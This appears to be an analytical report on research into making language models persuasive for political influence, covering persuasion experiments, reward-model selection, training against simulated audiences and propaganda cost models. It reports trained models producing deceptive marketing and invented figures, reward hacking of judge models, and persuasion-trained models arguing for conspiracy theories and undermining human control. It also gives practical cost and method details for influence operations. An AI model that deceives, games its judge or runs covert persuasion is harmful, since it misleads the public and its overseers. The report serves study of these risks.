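The models replied in character to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In each discussion, they replied once to the original post and once to the comment the post's author found most convincing. A judge model then scored all 11,520 replies. The ranges below span the four models' averages.

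| Measure | Reply to the post | Reply to the counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the persona's style, tone and stance (1 to 5) | 4.1 to 4.4 | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Adherence to the ideology (0.9 to 4.6) | 3.4 to 3.7 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
| Far-left and far-right replies rated extreme | 42 to 64% | 69 to 85% |
| Replies close to the requested length | 3 to 25% | 20 to 59% |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 |

The models stayed in character and never refused. They differed little on the first two measures, so the persona mattered more than the choice of model. They were bad at keeping to the requested length, so their replies would need some extra editing. No human rated the replies, and the judge, Qwen3 30B, was one of the four models that wrote them.

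Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are now technically feasible on ordinary hardware. The experiment supports this for writing short replies, but it didn't involve running accounts or reaching an audience.

Graham and colleagues compared prompting with training by putting five of their training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and asking it the same questions as the trained versions. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that training did. On other topics, training produced a larger shift, and the prompt for the right-leaning version often had little effect. Describing a persona in the prompt strongly changed the model's tone but changed its views less consistently.

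The five examples were all about economics, but a propagandist who wants right-wing posts about crime can ask for them directly, which makes the gap on other topics less important. A campaign that knows its topics can probably get most of the slant from a prompt, in which case it doesn't need fine-tuning, even at a low price.

Training is more useful for a partisan chatbot open to the public, because its operator can't predict what people will ask. It might also keep the slant steady over a long conversation, where a prompted persona could give way to a user who keeps objecting. In a separate experiment, Gaebler and colleagues trained models to be less swayed by a user's opinion, though they tested this on feedback about poems, mathematical solutions and arguments. Olejnik tested only single short replies, and none of these studies compared a prompted persona with a trained one over a long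 exchange. Training also helps a covert operator hide the slant, because the prompt contains no political instructions for a user to extract.

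## The 77,000-person experiments: how much training adds to persuasion

Measuring whether a model's arguments change people's minds requires asking them what they think before and after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) did this with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 language models, some trained or adapted specifically to persuade.

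The 77,000-person experiments found that optimizing a model for persuasion can work, but the method that worked relied on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants and helped weak models much more than strong ones.

### How the experiments measured persuasion

The team recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people. Each participant received one of 707 political positions, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. They answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. Then they exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them of the position, and answered the same three questions again. The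 average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Most of the control group also chatted with a model, but about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats, dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end, adjusted for where people started. Suppose both groups start at 50, the control group ends at 51 and the other group ends at 60. The effect is 9 percentage points, because one of the ten points would probably have occurred without persuasion.

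One percentage point here means one point on the opinion scale, averaged over all participants. It doesn't mean that one person in a hundred changed sides. An effect of 9 points could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and many of those who moved could still be on the side they started on.

### Imitating good conversations and choosing good replies

The team tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, to imitate the persuader in about 9,000 conversations from their first experiment. They chose conversations that had moved people further than expected, given the participants' backgrounds and initial views. The fine-tuning added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

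One possible reason is that the training examples were noisy. How much someone's opinion changes depends on the person as well as on the arguments, so some of the conversations may have been selected because the participant was easy to persuade. A model can't learn much from copying those.

The second method used a reward model. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would have changed by the end. In the next experiment, Llama wrote 12 possible replies to each message a participant sent, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3.

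The table gives the persuasive effect of each version, in points:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Imitation | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Replies chosen by the reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model did much less for hosted models from OpenAI and xAI. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose among 20 replies. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, compared with an average effect of 9.8 points without the reward model.

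A simple approximation shows why the gain can vary so much. If the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one of them is

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the replies differ in persuasiveness (their standard deviation) and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' real persuasiveness. The last term, $m$, depends only on the number of replies. It is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight replies raise the gain by only about 15%. The differences between replies matter more. If a model always writes roughly the same thing, $\sigma$ is small and the reward model has little to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is what happened with the hosted models, whose developers had already trained them to answer consistently.

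Neither method is preference fine-tuning, since the team never trained a model on preference pairs. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested preference fine-tuning in an experiment with 835 Americans, who read short texts on ten political issues. The experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained on conspiracy websites, the second was also trained to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third was further trained on preference pairs. The labels for the pairs came from people who had rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument.

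Imitation increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Preference training added 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had nothing left to learn from the second. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from preference training, and its analysis plan wasn't registered in advance. Oddly, personalized texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones. In the UK experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points.

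The two studies had different results for imitation, perhaps because a model trained on conspiracy websites is easier to improve on than an ordinary chatbot. Neither provides evidence that training on preference pairs makes a model more persuasive.

### What the 51% compares

According to the paper's abstract, training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points with the reward model. This was the largest gain for any model in the study, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest starting score in that experiment. The average gain was about 32% for the two Llama models and about 6% for the hosted models.

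With the reward model choosing its replies, Llama 3.1 8B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 points in the same experiment. Fine-tuning Llama itself raised its score to only 6.7 points. Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford press release that fine-tuning could make tiny models that anyone can download as persuasive as the biggest commercial systems, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

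Someone hoping to avoid a provider's controls could run Llama on a private machine, but the system in the experiment also needed a hosted model, which OpenAI could have withdrawn. An operator might be able to train an open-weight reward model instead, but the experiments didn't test how well that would work.

### Model size, prompts and personal data

The team also measured how much persuasion depends on things other than persuasion training:

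| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, hosted models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

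Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much computing to train as the 8B version and was 1.7 points more persuasive. The 8B version with the reward model was more persuasive than the 405B version without it.

The largest gain in the table came from an update to GPT-4o. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. Anyone using the hosted model would have got this improvement without doing any training. Adding the reward model to the newer version raised its score only from 11.8 to 12.7.

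Prompting was nearly as effective as the best persuasion training and cost almost nothing. The team tried eight prompts, including ones that told the model to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points versus 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive, which is the 27% gain reported in the paper's abstract. The prompts to make moral appeals and to ask about people's views at length before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt.

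A later experiment casts some doubt on the information prompt. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same prompt to four newer chatbots and tested them on 12,988 participants recruited through Prolific. The issues were the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the percentage of people who supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so their figures aren't comparable with points on the UK scale. On immigration, the chatbots increased support by 19.6 percentage points with the information prompt and 21.0 with a plain one. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Across both issues, the information prompt clearly reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, but slightly increased the effects of the other three models.

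The UK result covers many more issues, so it is probably the better guide to the average effect. But a propagandist usually uses one model on a few issues, and can't assume the prompt will help with those.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a campaign video. On immigration, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. None of these chatbots had special training for persuasion. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation included about 600 words from the chatbot.

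Personalization had a surprisingly small effect, given the concern about political microtargeting. The UK team tried putting participants' views in the prompt, fine-tuning on personal data and giving the data to the reward model, but none of these methods added more than one point. Campaigns may therefore gain little from using data on each voter to write arguments, though the data could still help them decide whom to contact.

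To estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions, the team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The measured effect of these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points.

### More claims and more errors

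The more persuasive models tended to make more factual claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. The team checked this procedure on 198 messages with two professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' average accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 without it. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models persuade largely by giving a lot of information in a conversation.

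This explanation works better for prompting than for the reward model. In the Llama conversations, the reward model added an average of only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points each, those would account for about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. The calculation is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests the reward model also selected replies for other qualities.

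Most of the claims were accurate. The fact-checking model gave 81% of them a score above 50. But accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose:

- With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.
- That version's claims were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the less persuasive August 2024 version.
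- The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which didn't make them more persuasive, increased it by 4.9.
- In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Versions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, after accounting for the total number of claims. More likely, the models made more errors because they had to produce a lot of facts quickly.

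These errors raise production costs for an advocacy group that wants to keep its reputation, because somebody has to check the claims. Checking is harder in a live conversation than in an article, since nobody has time to review each reply. A covert operation may care less about accuracy, although an obvious mistake could still make people suspicious.

### After a month

A month later, the team contacted participants from the first experiment again. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In one set of conversations the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and in the other from 9.0 to 3.7.

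Some participants had read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message initially moved their opinions by 6.1 points, and after a month the effect was 3.0 points, almost the same as for the corresponding conversations. The estimates are uncertain, particularly for the message, but the advantage of conversation shrank significantly. A campaign that can't get people to chat may therefore have nearly as much lasting effect with a short text.

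The follow-up covered only GPT-4o without the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from training would last. A gain of two or three points could also be hard to detect after a month.

### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. They had to stay for at least two turns, and most continued after that, even though they could leave and keep their fee. Someone scrolling through social media has no such reason to read a stranger's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, detailed conversations that were most persuasive may be the hardest to get people to have in ordinary life.

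The experiments measured what happens after someone has paid for distribution. If only one person in a hundred replies to an operation's messages, a model with an effect of 9 points instead of 6 moves average opinion in the whole target group by 0.09 points instead of 0.06. Doubling the number of replies would shift average opinion more than adding the reward model does.

The setting could also have made the models look more persuasive than they are. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A control group that talks about cats can't correct for this, though the opinion changes that lasted a month are harder to explain this way. Participants also heard only the model's side of the argument.

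The consent form told participants that they might talk to an AI. An influence operation would normally present its model as a person, and the experiments didn't test whether that changes how persuasive the model is. People might trust a supposed neighbour more than a chatbot, or they might think a chatbot is better informed and less biased.

The participants were all in the UK and weren't a representative sample, although weighting by age, sex and education made little difference to the main results on model size. Chen and colleagues found large effects in the US as well. In a second experiment in November 2025, they tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on another 6,157 people. Across their two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. These experiments confirm that ordinary chatbots can change stated opinions, but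 didn't test training for persuasion.

The UK results on training come from models that were current in early 2025. The models available by late 2026 were much more capable, and the experiments suggest that a reward model would add less to a model that is already persuasive. But the reward model in these experiments chose only among replies written with the same prompt, and the team thinks it would have done better with replies written with different prompts.

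### The cost of measuring opinion change

The reward model learned from people's measured changes of opinion, so this was not zero-label training. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. Assuming participants earned $10 an hour, the conversations alone would have cost about $84,000, compared with less than $100 for the 10,000 AI judgements in the earlier cost ledger.

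A small firm could not reuse the data, because the team has kept the raw conversations private to protect the participants. A smaller dataset might be enough, but the paper doesn't report how the reward model's performance changed with the number of conversations.

The method also didn't change the weights of the model that talked to people. Fine-tuning is a one-off expense that doesn't make a model cost more to run, whereas choosing among replies adds to the cost of every conversation. With seven turns and 12 candidates per turn, the model has to write 84 replies instead of seven, and the reward model has to score them all. At the prices in the ledger, this would come to less than a dollar per conversation, which is affordable for a campaign aimed at a few thousand people but would add up to a large sum for one aimed at millions.

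In principle, developers could turn the reward model's choices into preference pairs, marking the highest-scoring reply as better and one of the others as worse. A model trained on these pairs might learn to write the better reply the first time, which would avoid the extra cost per conversation. Training the reward model would still require data from real people, unless simulated readers could replace them.

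## Training against a simulated audience: the Moloch's Bargain study

Simulating an audience costs very little. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small open-weight models to win sales, votes and likes from audiences simulated by another model. The trained models won more often, but in most tests they also produced more misleading or inflammatory text. A small follow-up with human shoppers suggested that the gain in sales was real. However, most other studies have found that models are poor at judging what persuades people.

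### An audience of 20 characters

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write compelling text that stayed faithful to the source.

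During training, the model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who commented on both versions and picked one. The two published biographies describe fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience was not a representative sample of American voters.

El and Zou trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why they preferred that version. Both methods use AI feedback, but neither trains directly on preference pairs.

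One training run took one to two GPU-hours, or $3 to $6 at the H100 price in the earlier cost ledger. The 20,480 audience choices would cost at most about $205 at the ledger's prices. The same number of human judgements would cost at least $20,000.

To measure harm, GPT-4o checked each finished text for one or two problems:

- **Sales:** deceptive claims of the kind that US consumer law forbids.
- **Elections:** populist language, and numbers that were not in the candidate's biography.
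- **Social media:** encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts, and numbers that were not in the article.

El and Zou call the invented numbers disinformation. In one example, a model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The measure would also count a correct figure from the model's training data as disinformation, and it would miss a false claim without numbers. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on each problem by hand. They agreed with 16 on dangerous encouragement and 18 on each of the other problems.

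### What the headline figures compare

The paper's abstract pairs a gain with a harm for each job. Two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs:

| Pair in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Share of texts with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% to 2.60% |
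| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% to 4.79% |

The gains are percentage points above 50%. "6.3% more sales" means that 56.3% of the time, simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's. They had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment couldn't show whether total sales would rise.

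The harms are relative increases, some from a very low level. Deceptive marketing rose by about three pitches in a thousand, to 2.60%. This could be chance, because GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

In the election task, the run that gained 4.9 points in vote share produced 26.2% more disinformation, not the 22.3% given in the abstract. On social media, Qwen's invented numbers nearly tripled, but Llama's fell from 7.78% of posts to 5.53% with the same method. Overall, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem.

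One likely reason is that the simulated readers saw only the finished texts. They couldn't compare a post with the article, so an invented figure could make the post more striking without counting against it. El and Zou suggest that real readers, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrication. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims didn't seem to increase persuasion.

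The harm also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with an age, sex, education level, income and type of area, the trained models still won more often, and populist language and deceptive marketing still increased. But the average rise in election disinformation fell from about 25% to zero, and the rise in social media disinformation fell from 188.6% to 77.4%. A developer who trains against a simulated audience therefore can't easily predict which harmful behaviors the model will learn.

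### A test with real shoppers

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to 40 people recruited through Prolific, and kept the answers of the 38 who passed attention checks. Each person saw about half of the 49 products and said which description would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

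This is the best evidence that a simulated audience can teach a model something that works on people, but the test was small. The significance calculation overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them. El and Zou also tested only the sales descriptions on people, not the campaign statements or social media posts, and picking the better of two descriptions is much easier than changing one's mind about a political question.

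### Can a model predict who will change their mind?

Anthropic had already tried to automate the measurement of opinion change. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), it recruited 3,832 people, some to write arguments and others to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The team then had models do the rating, but their scores did not correlate well with the human results. Anthropic suggested as possible reasons that models may favour their own writing, tend to agree with any argument, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

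Newer models do only a little better. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView, where posters mark the replies that changed their minds. They built 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had worked and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 did best and was right 59% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which played El and Zou's audience, did worst, at 54%.

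Some of these errors have little to do with the models. A reply may fail because the poster was in a bad mood or had stopped reading. The study didn't test how well people could predict the same outcomes. Random errors also matter less in training than in a single prediction, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. This may explain how GPT-4o mini could be so unreliable on Reddit and still improve sales pitches.

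Chen and colleagues found several consistent biases in the models' judgments, and such biases don't cancel out. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material and used confident language. The models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, were unaffected by confident language, and gave too much weight to signs of credibility. They also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so adding a second judge model may do little to correct the first.

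These shared habits also complicate an otherwise encouraging result from *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B to persuade Llama 3.1 8B. In three-round conversations, the average gain on a seven-point scale rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained model also did better against Mistral and Qwen, which were not used in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener, though it may have learned quirks that all three share.

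Cheng and You asked 45 people to look at transcripts, and these people judged the simulated listener's changes of mind mostly reasonable in direction and size. This shows that the changes were plausible, but not that the same arguments would have moved the 45 people themselves. The simulated listeners also differed widely. Before training, the same persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points and Llama by 0.21, and the study doesn't show which is closer to a person.

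### Simulated customers who stay interested

Simulated listeners can also misrepresent whether real listeners are engaged. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a model read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

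The simulation was accurate for customers who eventually paid. Those who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of their simulated ones. Their simulated versions were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the purchase. Telling the model it could be bored or impatient didn't solve this, because it mostly made the eventual buyers seem less interested than they really were.

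After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A model trained against the simulated customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. The same error would be serious in political persuasion, where most people who see a message ignore it. In El and Zou's study, every member of the simulated audience had to choose a product, a candidate or a post, so none could ignore the messages.

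Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to build a better simulated listener. They asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5 and found that about half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted early and then moved partly back. Their simulated listener assigns probabilities to a set of related beliefs, and each argument changes the probabilities of the beliefs it bears on. It scored 81 on a 100-point scale of human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary prompted model. However, GPT-5.4 gave those scores, so a model was again substituting for human judgement. The choice of listener also changed which persuader models ranked highest, so a developer using the wrong simulation could pick the wrong model.

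Simulated targets can also be too strict. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 succeeded with human targets 58% of the time in one experiment and 66% in another, using methods that would not have persuaded the rational artificial target in an earlier experiment. Training against that target would have discouraged methods that work on people.

### How the score can rise while persuasion stands still

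Suppose a model writes two kinds of message. One raises a new point and the other echoes the reader's own words. Both move real readers by 3 points, but the judge model has a weakness for echoes:

| Message | Judge's score | Real opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a new point | 4 | 3 |
| Echoes the reader | 8 | 3 |

Before training, the model echoes the reader in 20% of its messages, so its average score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. Training rewards the higher score, so the share of echoes rises to 90%. The average score rises 58%, to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, but real readers still move by 3 points.

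If echoes were less persuasive and moved readers by only 2 points, the real effect would fall from 2.8 to 2.1 while the score rose by the same 58%. The Reddit results give some evidence for this concern, since posters there preferred new material and the models preferred the opposite.

This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking, and it usually gets worse with more training. At first the model can improve in ways that both the judge and real readers like. Once those improvements run out, it can raise its score only by exploiting the judge's mistakes. El and Zou went through their training data once, so their test with shoppers doesn't show what would happen with much more training.

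A developer can detect the problem only by testing the model on people. El and Zou paid participants $12 an hour, so a test like theirs with 40 people for half an hour each would cost $240, about as much as the training run. But that test measures which text people prefer, not whether the text changes their opinions. Detecting a change of opinion of one or two points takes thousands of participants, which would cost far more than the training.

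Another option is to train on existing human ratings. This avoids the biases of a judge model, but the ratings can be too noisy for a model to learn much from. Dalmiere and colleagues made their preference pairs from data Anthropic had published, which included its arguments and the opinion changes they produced. Only three people had rated each argument, so many pairs may have had the wrong winner. This may help explain why preference training added so little in their experiment.

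### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Anthropic's data has also shown that training on harmless persuasion can have wider effects. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the arguments, after removing the 280 that the data labelled as deceptive. They then gave the model a claim and a simulated user who disagreed with it, without telling the model to persuade anyone. The table shows how often its first reply tried to win the user over to the claim:

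| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial view | 78% | 77% |
| Undermining human control, for example by ignoring laws on AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful act | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, while the trained one tended to take a side and defend it. A company that trains a chatbot to sell could therefore end up with one that argues for conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, without any training, but this did not reliably make it more inclined to persuade. The results come from one small model trained only on persuasive arguments, so they don't show that training for ordinary helpfulness has the same effect.

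They also count attempts to persuade, whether or not those attempts succeed. FAR.AI, the research organisation that introduced the original version of the test in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, chose this measure partly because it considers simulated people an unreliable guide to what real people believe.

Models can also change people's opinions without instructions to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who discussed an issue aloud with a model that had no such instructions changed their opinions more than a control group did. General training may strengthen this effect. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model more persuasive in the UK experiments, although the researchers had told both versions to persuade.

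## Two cost studies: the price of a post and the price of a vote

A better model is worth paying for only if it lowers an operator's costs or persuades more people than the same money would if spent another way. Two studies provide figures for checking this. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates what propagandists pay for a usable social media post. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a campaign pays to win over one voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

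In Musser's formula, a cheaply fine-tuned model can recover its training cost within a few thousand posts, but the total saving is small. In the second study, nearly all the money is spent on recruiting people, and better arguments don't reduce that cost.

### What a propagandist pays for a post

Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared a person who writes every post with a person who checks a model's drafts. The comparison uses five quantities:

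- *w* is the worker's hourly wage.
- *L* is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour.
- *α* is how many times faster the worker can prompt for and check a draft than write a post.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.
- *IC* is the inference cost, meaning the price of generating one draft.

A handwritten post costs *w*/*L*. A draft costs *w*/(*αL*) in the worker's time plus *IC*, and each usable post takes 1/*p* drafts on average. The model therefore saves money when

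$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right) < \frac{w}{L}$$

If inference is free, this reduces to *α* > 1/*p*, the rule of thumb that Goldstein and colleagues, Musser among them, had proposed earlier.

The wages come from press reports about Russia. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, an apparently related group, and was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The agency's earlier Twitter staff had to produce only five or six tweets an hour.

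Musser drew wages and outputs at random from these ranges 10,000 times and got an expected cost of $0.44 per handwritten post. The lowest possible cost is $0.06 and the highest is $1.91.

The random draws treat pay and output as unrelated, but in the reports low pay went with high output. Cyber Front Z's figures imply 6 to 14 cents a comment, and the older agency's imply 46 cents to $1.91 a tweet. The average of 44 cents falls outside both ranges. It is close to the 50 cents Chinese propagandists supposedly earned per post, but this is weak support for the average because later research suggests most of them were salaried officials.

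The speed of checking is even less certain. Nobody had measured it for propaganda, so Musser took a range of 2 to 10 for *α* from studies of programmers who accepted or rejected an AI's suggested code.

On average, a model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable. The 95% range was 12% to 51%, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about *α*. A highly reliable model cut the cost per post by up to 70%. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. In the data Twitter released up to December 2021, only networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed ten million posts.

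Musser assumed that generating a draft cost between $0.0006 and $0.024, based on 2023 prices. At the GPU rents in the earlier cost ledger, a draft from a small open-weight model costs about $0.0003. Putting that price into Musser's formula lowers the average threshold from about 25% to 20%. It can't go much lower, because the remaining cost is for the person who checks the drafts.

### The same sums with a cheap training run

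Musser also concluded that even states running many large operations would be unlikely to save money by training their own models from scratch. The calculation compares a $4.6 million model whose drafts are all usable with an open-weight model fine-tuned for $600 to make 85% of its drafts usable. The $4.6 million figure is an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. The more expensive model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts.

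By one estimate, the Chinese government posts 448 million social media comments a year. But many separate offices write them, so no single office would recover the cost of developing a model. A new open-weight model might also outperform the state's own model before the state's had paid for itself.

Fine-tuning is a different matter. Suppose a handwritten post costs $0.44, checking is five times as fast as writing and a draft costs $0.01 to generate. Each draft then costs $0.088 + $0.01 = $0.098. Suppose also that half of an ordinary model's drafts are usable and that a $500 training run raises this to 80%:

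- Before training, a usable post costs $0.098 / 0.5 = $0.196.
- After training, it costs $0.098 / 0.8 = $0.1225.

The run saves 7.35 cents a post and pays for itself after about 6,800 posts. Over 50,000 posts it saves about $3,700, or $3,200 after the cost of the run. At the wages Musser used, $3,700 is three or four months' pay for one worker.

All of these inputs are assumptions. In the table, each row after the first changes one of them.

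| Change | Saving per usable post | Posts needed to recover $500 | Saving over 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.074 | 6,800 | $3,675 |
| Generating a draft costs $0.0003 | $0.066 | 7,550 | $3,310 |
| A handwritten post costs $0.10, as at Cyber Front Z | $0.023 | 22,200 | $1,125 |
| A handwritten post costs $1.33 (15 an hour at $20 an hour) | $0.208 | 2,400 | $10,375 |
| Checking is ten times as fast as writing | $0.041 | 12,300 | $2,025 |
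| Checking is only twice as fast as writing | $0.153 | 3,300 | $7,625 |
| Training raises the usable share from 90% to 95% | $0.006 | 87,200 | $287 |

When checking a post is only twice as fast as writing one, a usable post from the ordinary model costs $0.46, which is more than writing it by hand. The saving in that row is therefore measured against writing by hand.

Cheaper inference slightly reduces the value of training because each wasted draft costs less. Wages affect that value more, since an American consultant would save about nine times as much per post as Cyber Front Z would. Countries where propagandists earn the least therefore have the least to gain.

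The share of drafts that are usable matters most, and none of the training studies measured it. Musser's example assumed 85% for a model of GPT-3.5's quality, citing an experiment in which 16 of GPT-3's 18 propaganda articles argued the intended point. Arguing the intended point is a low standard for "usable", but late-2026 models write much better than GPT-3. If 90% of drafts are already usable, a $500 training run that adds five percentage points loses money over 50,000 posts. Training could even lower the share if it made the model's answers extreme, like those of Graham and colleagues' economics model.

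The $500 also excludes staff costs. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $70 an hour would add $5,600 and raise the break-even point from 6,800 posts to 83,000. For a small operator without technical skills, paying an engineer is a much bigger obstacle than paying for GPUs or AI judgements.

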